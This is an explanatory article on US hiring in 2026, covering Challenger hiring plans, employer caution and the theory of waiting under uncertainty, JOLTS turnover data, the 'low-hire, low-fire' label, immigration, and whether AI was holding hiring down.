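Andy Challenger was cautious about the rise for this reason. In the August report, he said employers did not appear to be filling the positions quickly and questioned whether they would find workers with the right skills. The firm had not distinguished between plans and hiring in this way when it reported the record low in February.

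Employers announced 4.4 job cuts for every planned hire over the first eight months of 2026, compared with 10.2 in the same period of 2025 and about 20 in January 2026 alone.

#### The autumn

Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported that hiring plans for January to November 2026 were up 36% from 497,151 in the same period of 2025, so the total was about 676,000. Subtracting the plans announced by August leaves about 556,000 for September to November.

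September to November accounted for about 147,000 of the year's 179,000 increase in hiring plans. Much of that 147,000 was probably holiday hiring. *U.S. Companies Announce Fewest October Job Cuts in Three Years* (Bramwell, 2026) linked October's rise in hiring plans to companies preparing for the holiday shopping season. In 2025, holiday jobs made up 372,520 of the 409,525 plans announced in those three months, leaving only about 37,000 others. If holiday hiring plans had not risen in 2026, the others would have had to increase fivefold to produce the extra 147,000.

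One or two companies could account for most of the increase. For example, a single announcement as large as the one UPS made in 2024 would make up 85% of the autumn's rise.

The comparison with 2025 also starts from a low base. That year's total hiring plans were the lowest since 2010, and its count of seasonal jobs was the lowest since Challenger began tracking them. By the end of November 2026, employers had announced roughly 676,000 hiring plans, still 11% below the 761,954 announced in the same period of 2024, which had an almost identical January count.

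## Whether the figure showed employer caution

Employer caution means putting off otherwise worthwhile hiring because the outlook is uncertain. A low count of hiring plans cannot show this by itself, because several other causes would produce the same number. Employer surveys from the winter of 2025–26 are better evidence. They suggest that some employers were waiting for a clearer outlook, but not that plans to add staff were unusually rare.

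Suppose a furniture maker announced no hiring plans in January. The table gives five possible reasons. To separate caution from the others, it helps to ask whether the company would start hiring if it became certain about future demand without expecting demand to be higher.

| Explanation | The furniture maker's situation | Would certainty make it start hiring? |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | Another carpenter would probably pay off, but a tariff decision is pending | Yes |
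| Weak demand | It expects too few orders to keep another carpenter busy | No |
| Worker shortage | It wants a carpenter and cannot find one | No, it is already trying |
| Earlier overhiring | It still has more carpenters than it needs | No |
| Silence | It is hiring carpenters but has not published a number | No, it is already hiring |

A clear decision on tariffs would get the cautious company hiring, but might do nothing for a company with too few orders.

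### From a low count to caution

The argument that the figure showed caution is that employers announced few hiring plans because they had few, and that they had few because doubt was holding them back.

The 5,306 hiring plans in January 2026 set the record low by only 70 jobs, but even three times as many would have been a low count for January.

It is harder to infer few plans from few announcements, because most employers never announce their hiring. But this was also true in earlier years, so if companies' habits of announcing stay the same, a fall in announcements should reflect a fall in plans, at least among the large companies that tend to announce. Those habits do change, however, as UPS's disappearance from Challenger's list of seasonal employers suggests.

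Few hiring plans don't necessarily show doubt among employers, since weak demand or earlier overhiring would also reduce plans. Supporters of the caution reading can point to comments from people who watched employers closely. A March 2026 article from SHRM, an association for human resources managers, attributed the slowing labor market partly to caution about tariffs and immigration policy. It quoted Noah Yosif, chief economist of the American Staffing Association, who said employers were waiting for "more certainty about long-term business conditions". Yosif also mentioned doubts about whether employers could afford more staff. These comments were about the labor market in general, not the Challenger count.

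Andy Challenger's "less-than-optimistic" remark was about the job cuts, so it does not establish whether the hiring figure showed caution. He reasoned that companies must have decided on most of January's cuts at the end of 2025. Challenger, Gray & Christmas gave no reason for the low hiring figure. The firm sorts job cuts into 28 stated reasons but publishes nothing similar for hiring plans. Pessimism also differs from caution, since an employer who is sure that sales will fall has no reason to put off a decision.

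### Why uncertainty delays hiring

Hiring involves costs that an employer cannot recover, such as advertising the job and training the new worker. If the employer will soon know more about demand, waiting can keep it from wasting that money.

For example, suppose a worker costs $6,000 to hire for a job that will last four quarters. The worker will bring in $12,000 a quarter if demand holds and lose the company $8,000 a quarter if it falls, and the two outcomes are equally likely. After one quarter, the company will know whether demand has fallen and can dismiss the worker if it has.

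| Choice | If demand holds | If demand falls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire now | 4 × $12,000 − $6,000 = $42,000 | −$8,000 − $6,000 = −$14,000 | $14,000 |
| Wait one quarter | 3 × $12,000 − $6,000 = $30,000 | $0 | $15,000 |

Hiring now is worth $14,000 on average, but waiting is worth $15,000, so the company waits.

Now suppose the worker is certain to bring in $2,000 a quarter, the average of the two uncertain outcomes. Hiring now is worth 4 × $2,000 − $6,000 = $2,000. Waiting is worth 3 × $2,000 − $6,000 = $0, so the company hires immediately. Average demand is the same in both cases, so the company waits in the first case only because demand is uncertain.

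If the unrecoverable cost of hiring were less than $4,000, the company would do better to hire at once, even with uncertain demand. Difficulty in dismissing workers makes waiting more attractive. If the company had to keep the worker for all four quarters, hiring now would be worth only $2,000, while waiting would still be worth $15,000.

Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, worked out the general theory for investments such as factories in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980, published in a journal in 1983). He showed that a company should commit only if delay would cost more than the probability of regretting the commitment times the size of the mistake. In the example, delay gives up a 50% chance of earning $12,000, or $6,000 on average, but avoids a 50% chance of losing $14,000, or $7,000 on average, so the company should wait. Bernanke described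 the motive for waiting as "essentially caution", but even a company that enjoys gambling can gain by waiting for better information. Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty*, apply this reasoning to hiring as well as to equipment, and call the benefit the option value of waiting.

Bernanke pointed out that uncertainty gives a company no reason to delay if that uncertainty is unlikely to shrink soon. If the company in the example could not learn about demand until the four quarters were over, hiring now would be worth $2,000 and waiting would be worth nothing, just as in the case without uncertainty. A court ruling due within weeks can therefore delay more hiring than a vague worry about the next decade.

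The theory also predicts how long a pause should last. Bloom (2007), in *The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks*, built a model of companies' hiring and investment and fitted it to data on US firms. When Bloom simulated a large, temporary rise in uncertainty, hiring fell sharply for about four months and then bounced back as companies caught up. In monthly US data from 1963 to 2005, industrial production followed a similar pattern after big jumps in stock market volatility, falling by about 1% within four months and rebounding from the seventh. Changes in interest rates or in the level of share prices had slower effects that lasted two to three years.

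Choi, Furceri and Yoo (2025) compared industries and countries that differ in how hard it is to reverse hiring and firing. They found that uncertainty mainly affects how many people have jobs rather than how many hours they work. This supports the idea that uncertainty affects hiring itself.

Bloom's results suggest a rough test for caution, which should cause a short drop in hiring followed by a rebound, whereas weak demand should cause a longer slump. Announced hiring plans were often very low from December 2023 to January 2026, which is much too long for a single pause. The many shocks of 2025 could have extended a pause, but the low counts started before that year.

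### Uncertainty and the Challenger count

Uncertainty about government policy rose in January 2026. The monthly index in Baker, Bloom and Davis's *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for United States* (2026) rose 24%, from 205 in December to 254 in January. A version based only on newspapers rose by a third (Baker and colleagues, 2026). Readings had already reached record highs in 2025, according to Nebraska Farm Bureau's *Uncertainty Reigns* (2026).

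Some of this uncertainty gave companies a reason to wait. York, in *Trade Policy Uncertainty Isn't Going Anywhere*, described a week in which the Supreme Court had still not ruled on the president's power to impose tariffs. That week, the president dropped a tariff threat against eight European allies over Greenland, then threatened Canada with 100% tariffs. An importer thinking of hiring had good reason to wait for the ruling, even though it might not settle everything.

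However, announced hiring plans did not consistently move in the opposite direction to the index. August 2025 fit the caution reading: Baker and colleagues reported an index of 254, and hiring plans were at their lowest on record. But the index stayed high, at 255 in February 2026 and 260 in March, while hiring plans more than doubled in each of those months. If policy uncertainty had been the main cause of January's low count, hiring plans should have rebounded only after the uncertainty eased.

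Monthly member surveys by the National Federation of Independent Business (NFIB), a small-business association, allow a longer comparison. *Small Business Economic Trends* (Dunkelberg and Wade, 2026) reports an uncertainty index, based on how often owners answer "don't know" or "uncertain" to six questions. It also reports the net percentage of owners planning to add jobs, which is the percentage expecting to employ more people in three months minus the percentage expecting to employ fewer. The table compares both measures with Challenger's count.

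| January | NFIB uncertainty index | Net share of small firms planning to add jobs | Challenger hiring plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 80 | 17% | 72,063 |
| 2022 | 71 | 26% | 77,630 |
| 2023 | 76 | 19% | 32,764 |
| 2024 | 73 | 14% | 5,376 |
| 2025 | 100 | 18% | 6,089 |
| 2026 | 91 | 16% | 5,306 |

The January 2024 count makes it harder to read the 2026 figure as a sign of caution. Challenger counted almost as few hiring plans that month, but small firms were much less uncertain than in January 2026. Their uncertainty index was 73, close to the historical average of 68 given by Trading Economics' *US Small Business Optimism Down for 2nd Month*. In January 2022, when the index was 71, Challenger counted 77,630 plans. Large companies may have felt differently from small ones, but a very low January count does not seem to require unusual uncertainty.

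The table also weakens the inference that few announcements meant few hiring plans. Small firms were about as likely to plan new jobs in January 2026 as in January 2021, even though employers announced plans for nearly 14 times as many hires in the earlier month.

### Whether employers planned less hiring

Three surveys asked employers about hiring around the time of the record low. NFIB sent its January questionnaire to 10,000 members and received 959 usable replies. In late 2025, Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta used their CFO Survey to ask financial executives what their firms were doing about staffing in light of the outlook for 2026 (Richmond Fed, *CFO Outlook for 2026*, 2025).

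ManpowerGroup, a staffing company, asks more than 6,000 US employers whether they expect to add or cut staff in the coming quarter. Its headline figure is the percentage expecting an increase minus the percentage expecting a decrease.

| Survey | When employers answered | US replies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManpowerGroup | October 2025 | More than 6,000 | Net 27% expected to add staff |
| Richmond Fed | 11 November to 1 December 2025 | 548 | 40% were hiring for new positions |
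| Dunkelberg and Wade | January 2026 | 959 | Net 16% planned to add jobs |
| ManpowerGroup | 1 January to 3 February 2026 | More than 6,000 | Net 38% expected to add staff |
| Richmond Fed | 17 February to 5 March 2026 | 473 | Most firms were still hiring |

Over almost exactly the weeks covered by Challenger's record low, ManpowerGroup found that the net share of US employers expecting to add staff had instead risen, from 27% to 38%. Its report, *Global Hiring Intentions Strengthen as Employment Outlook Hits Returns to 2022 Levels* (2026), described this as "resilient labor demand". The figure is seasonally adjusted, so the approach of spring does not explain the rise.

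ManpowerGroup's figure may be too optimistic. In March, after a poor official jobs report for February, its regional president, Ger Doyle, told SHRM that employers had been "far more restrained in their hiring plans" than forecasters expected. The figure also counts employers rather than jobs, so 100 firms adding one person each can outweigh one firm cutting thousands.

Small firms' plans were not especially weak either. A net 16% planned to add jobs in January, down only one point from December and above the long-run average of 11% (NFIB, 2026). NFIB also corrected its January employment index, which combines six measures, from 101.6 to 102.6. The corrected figure showed almost no change from December, whereas the first had suggested a fall of nearly a point.

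The same survey had one weak result. Only 50% of owners had hired or tried to hire, the lowest share since May 2020, although it recovered to 54% in February. Hiring plans may also have become a less reliable guide to what firms do. MNI's *New NFIB Small Business Employment Composite Points To Stabilization* noted that small firms' hiring plans had usually moved with private payroll growth but had recently looked much healthier than payrolls.

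Financial executives predicted, on average, that their firms' full-time employment would rise by 2.1% in 2026, slightly less than the 2.4% they had predicted a quarter earlier, according to the Richmond Fed's *CFO Outlook Holds Up Despite Continued Tariff Concerns, Uncertainty* (2026). Their firms were hiring more often to replace people than to fill new positions.

The Federal Reserve's *Beige Book Report* (2026) of 14 January, which summarizes comments from a non-random sample of local business contacts, described similar conditions. Eight of the twelve Federal Reserve districts reported no change in hiring, and firms that did hire were mostly filling vacancies left by departing workers. Employers rarely announce replacement hiring, so it could continue at a normal pace while Challenger's count fell.

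Large employers may have been an exception. In ManpowerGroup's October survey, US employers with at least 1,000 staff had the weakest hiring outlook, according to HR Brew (2025), a news site for human resources managers. Large companies probably make most of the announcements Challenger counts, so its low total may reflect their caution, even if it is weak evidence about employers in general.

### Whether employers were waiting

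ManpowerGroup's October survey comes closest to measuring caution directly. In the US, 37% of employers expected no change in staffing, and 22% of those, or about 8% of all employers, said they were in "wait-and-see mode". Some of the others may also have been waiting without describing it that way. Employers who expected no change could still have been replacing people who left, although HR Brew wrote that they would not make any hires.

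NFIB's January survey has stronger evidence of doubt. It asked owners whether the next three months would be a good time to expand substantially. About 14% said yes, 39% said no and 38% were uncertain. The uncertain owners most often cited economic conditions, followed by the political climate. Growth in this group was the main reason NFIB's uncertainty index rose seven points in January.

That doubt seems to have had little immediate effect on small firms' hiring plans, which slipped by only one point. They fell by four points in February, to a net 12%, but by then owners had become slightly less uncertain, and the uncertainty index had dropped to 88, according to NFIB's *Small Businesses Report Higher Sales and Less Uncertainty* (2026). But Dunkelberg and Wade (2026) reported in the February edition that the net share of owners expecting higher sales fell from 16% to 8%. This fits weak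 demand better than caution, although changes of a few points in a survey this small can be due to chance.

In late 2025, 17% of financial executives said their firms were laying off workers or leaving open positions unfilled, most often because of uncertainty about demand. The share of firms leaving jobs open out of caution could not have exceeded 17% and was probably much lower, because that figure includes layoffs and firms with other reasons. In the next survey, in February and March 2026, 58.6% of the firms cutting or not filling jobs cited financial constraints, which do not count as caution here.

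The Beige Book contained evidence on both sides. Several districts reported more use of temporary workers in January, and one contact said this allowed the firm "to stay flexible in uncertain times". This fits the theory, since a temporary worker usually costs less to hire and is easier to let go. But around Cleveland, contacts told the Federal Reserve that businesses had become more willing to make decisions despite the remaining uncertainty.

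#### Tariffs, costs and other reasons

Tariffs and trade policy were the top concern in the CFO Survey for the fifth quarter in a row in early 2026. Uncertainty ranked fourth, but it was the only major concern that executives mentioned more often than in the previous quarter, according to CFO Dive's *CFO uncertainty rises more than any other top concern during Q1*. Concern about tariffs does not always mean caution, because a tariff that a company expects to be permanent raises its costs and may make a new job unprofitable even without uncertainty. Employers blamed tariffs for only 294 of the job cuts they announced in January.

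Costs were also a common complaint. In the Federal Reserve's *Beige Book Report* (2026) of 4 March, contacts in several districts attributed flat or falling employment to higher non-labor costs, softer demand, or uncertainty. Among small-business owners in January, 13% named insurance as their biggest problem and 12% named inflation. Only 3% named financing and interest rates, compared with a record high of 37%. Interest rates therefore do not look like a major reason for small firms to hold back, although they may have mattered more in industries such as construction.

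Other small firms wanted workers but could not find them. In January, 31% of small firms had openings they could not fill, above the historical average of 24%. Of the owners who were hiring or trying to hire, 88% said they had few or no qualified applicants.

For large companies, earlier overhiring is a plausible explanation. Raj Namboothiry, a senior executive at Manpower's US business, told HR Brew that many had overhired during the "Great Resignation", the wave of quitting after the pandemic, and were deciding whether to keep those workers. Andy Challenger also gave overhiring as one reason for Amazon's job cuts in January.

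ManpowerGroup asked employers worldwide why they planned to reduce staff, and 29% cited economic challenges, 24% lower demand for some roles and 20% automation (*Employers Shift to Precision Hiring Strategy*, 2025). These answers cover cuts rather than decisions not to hire, and do not separate uncertainty from a poor outlook. Fortune (2025) emphasized weak demand and difficult economic conditions in its article on the survey, while HR Brew emphasized uncertainty.

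#### After the war with Iran began

Evidence that employers were waiting became clearer after the US began military action against Iran in late February. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Small Business Index Q1 2026* (2026), based on interviews held nearly all after the fighting started, reported that small firms were cutting back their hiring and investment plans. The Chamber also said, apparently from the same poll, that the share of small firms planning to add staff over the next year had dropped from 42% to 30%. It suggested that many owners were choosing to wait and see.

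By April, business contacts were telling the Federal Reserve that the conflict had complicated their hiring decisions, and many firms had adopted a wait-and-see approach. In the CFO Survey of May and June, 57.1% of the firms that were laying off workers or leaving jobs unfilled blamed uncertain demand, according to the Richmond Fed's *CFOs Concerned About Inflation, Cost Pressures* (2026). This later caution can't explain the January count. Challenger also counted more hiring plans in each month from February to May than in January, even as more employers said they were waiting.

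## Whether the United States had a low-hire labor market

The United States had a low-hire labor market in January 2026. The evidence comes from JOLTS, not from Challenger's count, which recorded only about one hiring plan for every 1,000 hires. In every month of 2025, the hires rate (hires as a percentage of total employment) was between 3.2% and 3.4%, compared with about 3.9% before the pandemic. Hiring had been weak for about two years by January, and it was still weak in October 2026, even though payrolls were growing much faster by then.

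### Where the phrase came from

The idea of a low-hire, low-fire labor market, with few hires and few layoffs, appeared in several forms in 2024. Indeed Hiring Lab (2024), the research arm of the job site Indeed, described a "limited hiring, limited firing" market in July, and Axios published *The no-hire, no-fire labor market* (2024) in October. Aditya Bhave, an economist at Bank of America, used the exact phrase "low-hire, low-fire" in a research note on 26 November. Canal (2024) reported the note on Yahoo Finance the next day, in *The US labor market has become 'low-hire, low-fire'*. The bank's economists repeated the phrase in December, according to CNBC's *‘Low-hire, Low-fire’* (2024). Bhave may not have been the first to use it, but the bank helped to spread it.

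The idea reached a wider audience in September 2025, when Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, described a "low-firing, low-hiring environment" at a press conference (St. Louis Fed, *The Effects of a “Low-Fire, Low-Hire” Economy on Workers*, 2026). He still described both layoffs and hiring as low in December (Federal Reserve, *Chair Powell’s Press Conference*, 2025).

Some people use "low-fire" to mean few layoffs and others use it to mean few separations of any kind, as the Cleveland Fed's *The "Low-Hire, Low-Fire" Labor Market* (2026) points out. The difference is large because most people who leave a job quit. In 2025 there were 38.0 million quits and 21.2 million layoffs and discharges. The first meaning is closer to the ordinary sense of the words.

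### How payrolls can grow with little hiring

Payroll growth equals hires minus separations, so the same growth can come with much or little hiring. The table compares two economies with 160 million jobs each, slightly more than the US has.

| | Higher turnover | Lower turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Hires | 4.0%, or 6.40 million | 3.3%, or 5.28 million |
| Separations | 3.9%, or 6.24 million | 3.2%, or 5.12 million |
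| Payroll growth | 160,000 | 160,000 |

Two economies can each add 160,000 jobs a month even if employers in the second make 1.12 million fewer hires, or 17.5% fewer, than employers in the first. Someone who followed only the monthly payroll figure would not notice the difference. The second economy closely resembles the US in January 2026, when employers made 5.29 million hires and 5.11 million people left their jobs, according to the first estimates in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey News Release* (2026).

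Much of the missing hiring is replacement hiring. When a cook leaves one restaurant for another, the first restaurant needs a replacement. If it hires a cook from a third restaurant, that restaurant needs a replacement too. One resignation can lead to several hires without adding any jobs, so hiring falls when fewer people quit.

ZipRecruiter's *JOLTS Report Shows Low-Churn Labor Market* gives pre-pandemic monthly rates of 3.9% for hires, 2.3% for quits and 1.2% for layoffs. In 2025 the rates averaged 3.3%, 2.0% and 1.1%. The drop in quits equals about half the drop in hires, and the drop in layoffs about a sixth. Slower payroll growth accounts for most of the rest of the drop in hires, though rounding makes these shares approximate.

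Employers have fewer jobs to fill when few people quit, but people are also less likely to quit when few employers are hiring. The low number of quits therefore doesn't show that workers caused the fall in hiring. The Cleveland Fed notes that hires and quits usually rise and fall together. Both tend to be low in recessions, when layoffs are high. It was unusual for both to be low while layoffs were also low and the labor market was fairly healthy.

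### What this means for people looking for work

When hiring and layoffs are both low, people with jobs are relatively secure but find it harder to move to better jobs. Low layoffs don't help graduates looking for their first job, because they have no job to lose.

Unemployed people would have got only some of the 1.12 million missing hires in the example. When cooks move between restaurants, each move opens another vacancy, and only the last one goes to someone without a job. If employed people switched jobs less often and nothing else changed, unemployed people would have about as many chances to be hired as before.

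Data on the unemployed suggest that their chances of finding work got worse. In December 2025, about a quarter of them had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, the highest share in nearly four years, according to the St. Louis Fed. *Job Market Shows Signs of Strength as Hiring Picks Up* (Rainey, 2026) reported that by October 2026 the share was 27.6%, or nearly two million people, the highest since 2021. Low layoffs can also raise this share, because fewer people have recently become unemployed. But unemployment also lasted an average of 25.7 weeks in February 2026, the longest since December 2021, according to SHRM.

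Young people fared worst. Berger (2026), in *More hiring. More layoffs. Why you should be doing more of both*, argues that employers held down staff numbers by hiring less rather than laying off more, which protected older workers because most already had jobs. Over three years, unemployment rose slightly among people of prime working age but much more among those in their late teens and early twenties. Berger found this at all levels of education, so the problem was not limited to graduates seeking office jobs that artificial intelligence might affect.

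### The official figures for early 2026

Hiring was low in January 2026, but not at a record low. According to the St. Louis Fed, the hires rate fell to 2.8% in June 2009, at the end of the Great Recession, and was 4.1% as recently as early 2023. In August 2025 it was 3.2%, barely above its pandemic low of 3.1%. *Low-hire, low-fire job market for who?* (Zhao, 2025) pointed out that, before the pandemic, the rate had last been that low in March 2013. Unemployment was well above 7% in early 2013, compared with 4.3% in August 2025.

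The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated the hires rate for January 2026 at 3.3%, the same as in December. A later upward revision of 53,000 hires would raise it to about 3.4%. The quits rate was 2.0% and the layoff rate was 1.0%.

#### Job openings

Demand for workers seemed to weaken suddenly in December, when job openings fell to 6.54 million. Elizabeth Renter, an economist at the personal finance company NerdWallet, wrote in a commentary quoted by Wallace that the drop could mean employers were uncertain about the new year.

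The drop in job openings did not last. The bureau now puts December's openings at 6.55 million, and it first estimated January's at 6.95 million. Judging by the February change reported in Trading Economics' *US Job Openings Rise Modestly in October*, it then raised the January figure to about 7.24 million, which was more than in November.

Nearly half of the increase in job openings in the first January estimate came from finance and insurance, where openings rose from 129,000 to 313,000. A jump that large in one industry may reflect sampling error or a few big employers, so December's low was weak evidence of a change across the economy.

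#### Payrolls

The delayed official jobs report for January was better than expected. Employers added 130,000 jobs that month, and unemployment was 4.3%, according to *What does a low-hire, low-fire job market mean for workers* (Kaloi, 2026). Wiseman had reported that forecasters expected only about 70,000 new jobs.

The same report put job growth for all of 2025 at 181,000. A month later, the bureau lowered its figures for December and January by a combined 69,000, leaving December with a loss of 17,000 jobs. Almost all of this revision was to December. ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026) later gave average growth in 2025 as 9,700 jobs a month, or about 116,000 for the year, 65,000 below the earlier total. If December accounts for all of that difference, the revision lowered January's gain by only about 4,000 jobs, to about 126,000.

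The first estimate for February was a loss of 92,000 jobs, and unemployment rose to 4.4%. A strike at the health care company Kaiser Permanente accounted for about 31,000 of the lost jobs, because strikers temporarily drop out of the payroll count. Some economists also blamed cold weather. But Andrew Flowers, chief economist at the recruitment company Appcast, told SHRM that private employers outside health care had lost 58,000 jobs.

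Hiring fell again in February. The first estimate showed a drop of 498,000 hires, which brought the hires rate down to about 3.1%, as low as in the pandemic. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the drop, since a monthly change of about 355,000 hires is enough to be statistically significant by the test in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hires estimated rate and level changes between December 2025 and January 2026* (2026). The rate had recovered to 3.3% by April.

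### Whether January's job cuts ended the "low-fire" half

The strongest objection to the phrase was the 108,435 job cuts that employers had just announced. The total was high for Challenger's count but small relative to the US labor market. Employers made about 1.6 million layoffs and discharges in January, so the announced cuts would have been only about 7% of that total even if employers had carried them all out that month. Announced cuts rose by about 59,000 from January 2025, or 0.04% of total employment, which is too small to show up in a layoff rate rounded to one decimal place.

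In a routine revision, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimate of December's layoffs by 96,000, almost as many as all the job cuts Challenger counted in January.

The layoff rate did not rise in the following months either. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 1.0% to 1.1% from April to July and 1.0% in October. UPS had announced 30,000 of January's cuts, but layoffs in transportation, warehousing and utilities fell by 55,000 that month. From April to July, layoffs in the sector ranged from 104,000 to 128,000 a month, compared with 121,000 in July 2025. UPS may still have carried out all its cuts, since 30,000 spread over a year would be only about 2,500 a month.

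New claims for unemployment benefits are a quicker but less reliable test. In the week that ended on 31 January, they rose by 22,000 to 231,000, an eight-week high, after weeks close to two-year lows. Samuel Tombs, an economist at Pantheon Macroeconomics, told Wallace that weak holiday hiring probably caused those lows. Stores and delivery companies that had taken on fewer temporary workers had fewer to let go in January. The low claims were therefore not a sign of strength, and the rise was partly a return to normal.

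Most of the newly announced cuts were also too recent to affect claims. Large employers generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and some workers find new jobs before their old ones end.

The "low-fire" half of the phrase became more accurate after January 2026, even though that month's layoff announcements seemed to contradict it. Layoffs rose by 1.2 million in 2025, to 21.2 million, and the layoff rate reached 1.2% that October, matching ZipRecruiter's pre-pandemic figure. By October 2026, monthly layoffs were 324,000 lower than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026).

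### Why employers hired and fired so little

Uncertainty can discourage layoffs as well as hiring. In 2024, Axios described companies as reluctant to grow or shrink because the economy might speed up or slow down and catch them unprepared. Berger suggests that some companies also remembered being short of workers after the pandemic, when they had to replace people they had laid off. They could reduce their staff more gently by not replacing everyone who left. Berger says the reason for the low layoffs is not entirely clear.

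The Cleveland Fed puts more weight on a long decline in turnover. Hires and separations have been trending down since at least the mid-1990s, and research that also covers moves between occupations and regions dates the decline to the early 1980s or before. Perhaps half of it comes from demographic changes, mainly an aging and better-educated population, and economists do not fully understand the rest. If this explanation is right, hiring will probably not return to its old level even when employers become more confident.

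The long decline in hiring may explain why the hires rate was lower than in earlier periods of low unemployment, but it was too slow to explain all of the recent fall. The rate rose from 3.2% in March 2013 to about 3.9% before the pandemic, although the population was aging throughout that time. After early 2023, it fell from 4.1% to 3.3% in less than three years.

#### Lower immigration

Another possible cause is lower immigration. When fewer people join the workforce, employers need to add fewer jobs to keep unemployment steady. The number needed is roughly the growth in the adult population, multiplied by the share of adults who work or want to work (about 62% in early 2026) and by the share of those who have jobs (about 96%). If the adult population grew by 200,000 a month, employers would have to add about 119,000 jobs a month. If it grew by only 50,000, about 30,000 would be enough.

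In a September 2025 speech quoted in Calculated Risk's *Fed Chair Powell* (2025), Powell described something like a low-hire labor market. Employers had added an average of only 29,000 jobs a month over the summer, but unemployment had remained fairly stable over the past year. He saw a "marked slowing in both the supply of and demand for workers". In November 2026, ABC News' *US job postings jumped sharply in September* (2026) similarly noted that a forecast gain of 65,000 jobs would once have suggested a struggling economy, but could be enough to keep unemployment low with baby boomers retiring and immigration sharply reduced.

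Changes in unemployment support this. Unemployment rose slightly in 2025, when employers added about 10,000 jobs a month, and fell in 2026, when they added about 86,000 a month. This suggests that the monthly job growth needed to keep unemployment steady was somewhere between the two, although the monthly figures are noisy and other things changed as well.

Lower immigration is a good explanation for slow payroll growth, but not for most of the fall in hiring. If it reduced the number of new jobs needed by 150,000 a month and separations didn't change, employers would make 150,000 fewer hires a month, which would lower the hires rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. The rate in 2025 was 0.6 points lower than before the pandemic.

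The timing does not fit well either. Berger dates the start of unusually low hiring to late 2023, more than a year before the immigration crackdown of 2025. The run of very low hiring plans in Challenger's data also began in December 2023.

A shortage of workers should also have left employers with more unfilled jobs and pushed up pay. Instead, the share of jobs that were vacant fell from 7.5% in March 2022 to 4.0% in December 2025 (Irwin, 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*), and private-sector wage growth had slowed to about 3.4% a year by the end of 2025. Employers' demand for workers must therefore have weakened too, as Powell said.

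### Whether hiring recovered during 2026

By autumn, the labor market looked much healthier. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October, and unemployment fell to 4.1%. Payrolls had grown by an average of 86,000 a month since the start of the year, about nine times as fast as in 2025. October payrolls were 885,000 higher than a year earlier (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026*, 2026). Job openings reached 7.7 million, the most since May 2024.

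Hires hardly changed. The next table compares them with job openings for selected months. The figures for February, July and October 2026 are first estimates, and the hires rates for January and February are approximate.

| Month | Job openings (millions) | Hires (millions) | Hires rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 6.55 | 5.27 | 3.3% |
| January 2026 | 7.24 | 5.35 | 3.4% |
| February | 6.88 | 4.85 | 3.1% |
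| April | 7.59 | 5.22 | 3.3% |
| May | 7.54 | 5.25 | 3.3% |
| June | 7.18 | 5.33 | 3.4% |
| July | 7.27 | 5.05 | 3.2% |
| September | 7.53 | 5.47 | 3.4% |
| October | 7.74 | 5.37 | 3.4% |

From December to October, openings rose by 18% and hires by less than 2%. October's hires rate of 3.4% matched the revised rate for January, the average for 2024, and the rate in each month from March to June 2025. It had recovered from February's drop, but not from the longer slump. Reaching the pre-pandemic rate of 3.9% would have taken about 850,000 more hires in October.

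Payroll growth is the small difference between two large numbers, hires and separations, so it could improve this much without a visible rise in the hires rate. Going from 10,000 to 86,000 new jobs a month takes 76,000 more hires or fewer separations, about 0.05% of employment. A headline about faster "hiring" that refers to payroll growth may describe a month in which the hires rate did not change.

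Openings are harder to explain. Employers made about 80 hires for every 100 openings in December but only 69 in October. They may have been slower to choose someone or unable to find the right people. Some may also have advertised jobs they were in no hurry to fill. ZipRecruiter had already questioned the accuracy of the openings count in an earlier period when openings were high but hires and quits were low. Finance and insurance accounted for much of October's rise, as openings there rose by 162,000 to 443,000, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). The industry's openings had also swung widely the previous winter.

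The hiring plans that Challenger tracks rose strongly in 2026, but actual hires did not. Andy Challenger said in August that employers did not seem to be filling their announced positions quickly, which fits the JOLTS figures.

Employees quit 320,000 more jobs in October 2026 than in October 2025, which raised the quits rate from 1.9% to 2.1%. Layoffs fell by about the same number. People usually quit when they have another job or expect to find one, so workers may have become more confident. But the quits rate was still below its pre-pandemic level of 2.3% and had fallen slightly since September.

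Payrolls then stopped growing, at least for a month. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to AP's *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment nevertheless fell to 4.0%. The two figures can move in different directions because the jobs count comes from a survey of employers and the unemployment rate from a survey of households. Unemployment can also fall when people stop looking for work.

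The November payroll figure is a first estimate, and the bureau had just raised its figures for August and September by a combined 84,000. If it does not revise the earlier months again, the average gain for 2026 is now about 78,000 a month, still far above the 2025 average. The November loss could reflect fewer hires or more separations. The first estimates of both, from JOLTS, are due on 5 January 2027.

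## Whether artificial intelligence was holding hiring down

By January 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) may have reduced the hiring of young people for some office jobs. But the effects researchers have measured are too small to explain most of the general fall in hiring. Challenger's January report is little help, because it gives employers' reasons for cutting jobs but not for planning so few hires.

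### What employers told Challenger about AI

In January, employers cited AI for 7,624 job cuts, or 7% of the total. More than half of these probably came from the chemical company Dow, which cited a shift to AI and automation. Dow accounted for most of the 4,701 cuts in its industry.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed 54,836 of 2025's job cuts to AI, or 4.5% of the total. It put another 20,219 under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", so the firm could not always tell whether AI was the reason.

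Andy Challenger doubted that such figures could show AI's real effect on layoffs. He said that "the market appears to be rewarding companies that mention it". If investors like to hear that AI is replacing staff, a company cutting jobs because of weak sales has a reason to mention AI too. He did not blame AI for Amazon's January cuts, although the company's chief executive had said that AI would eliminate jobs.

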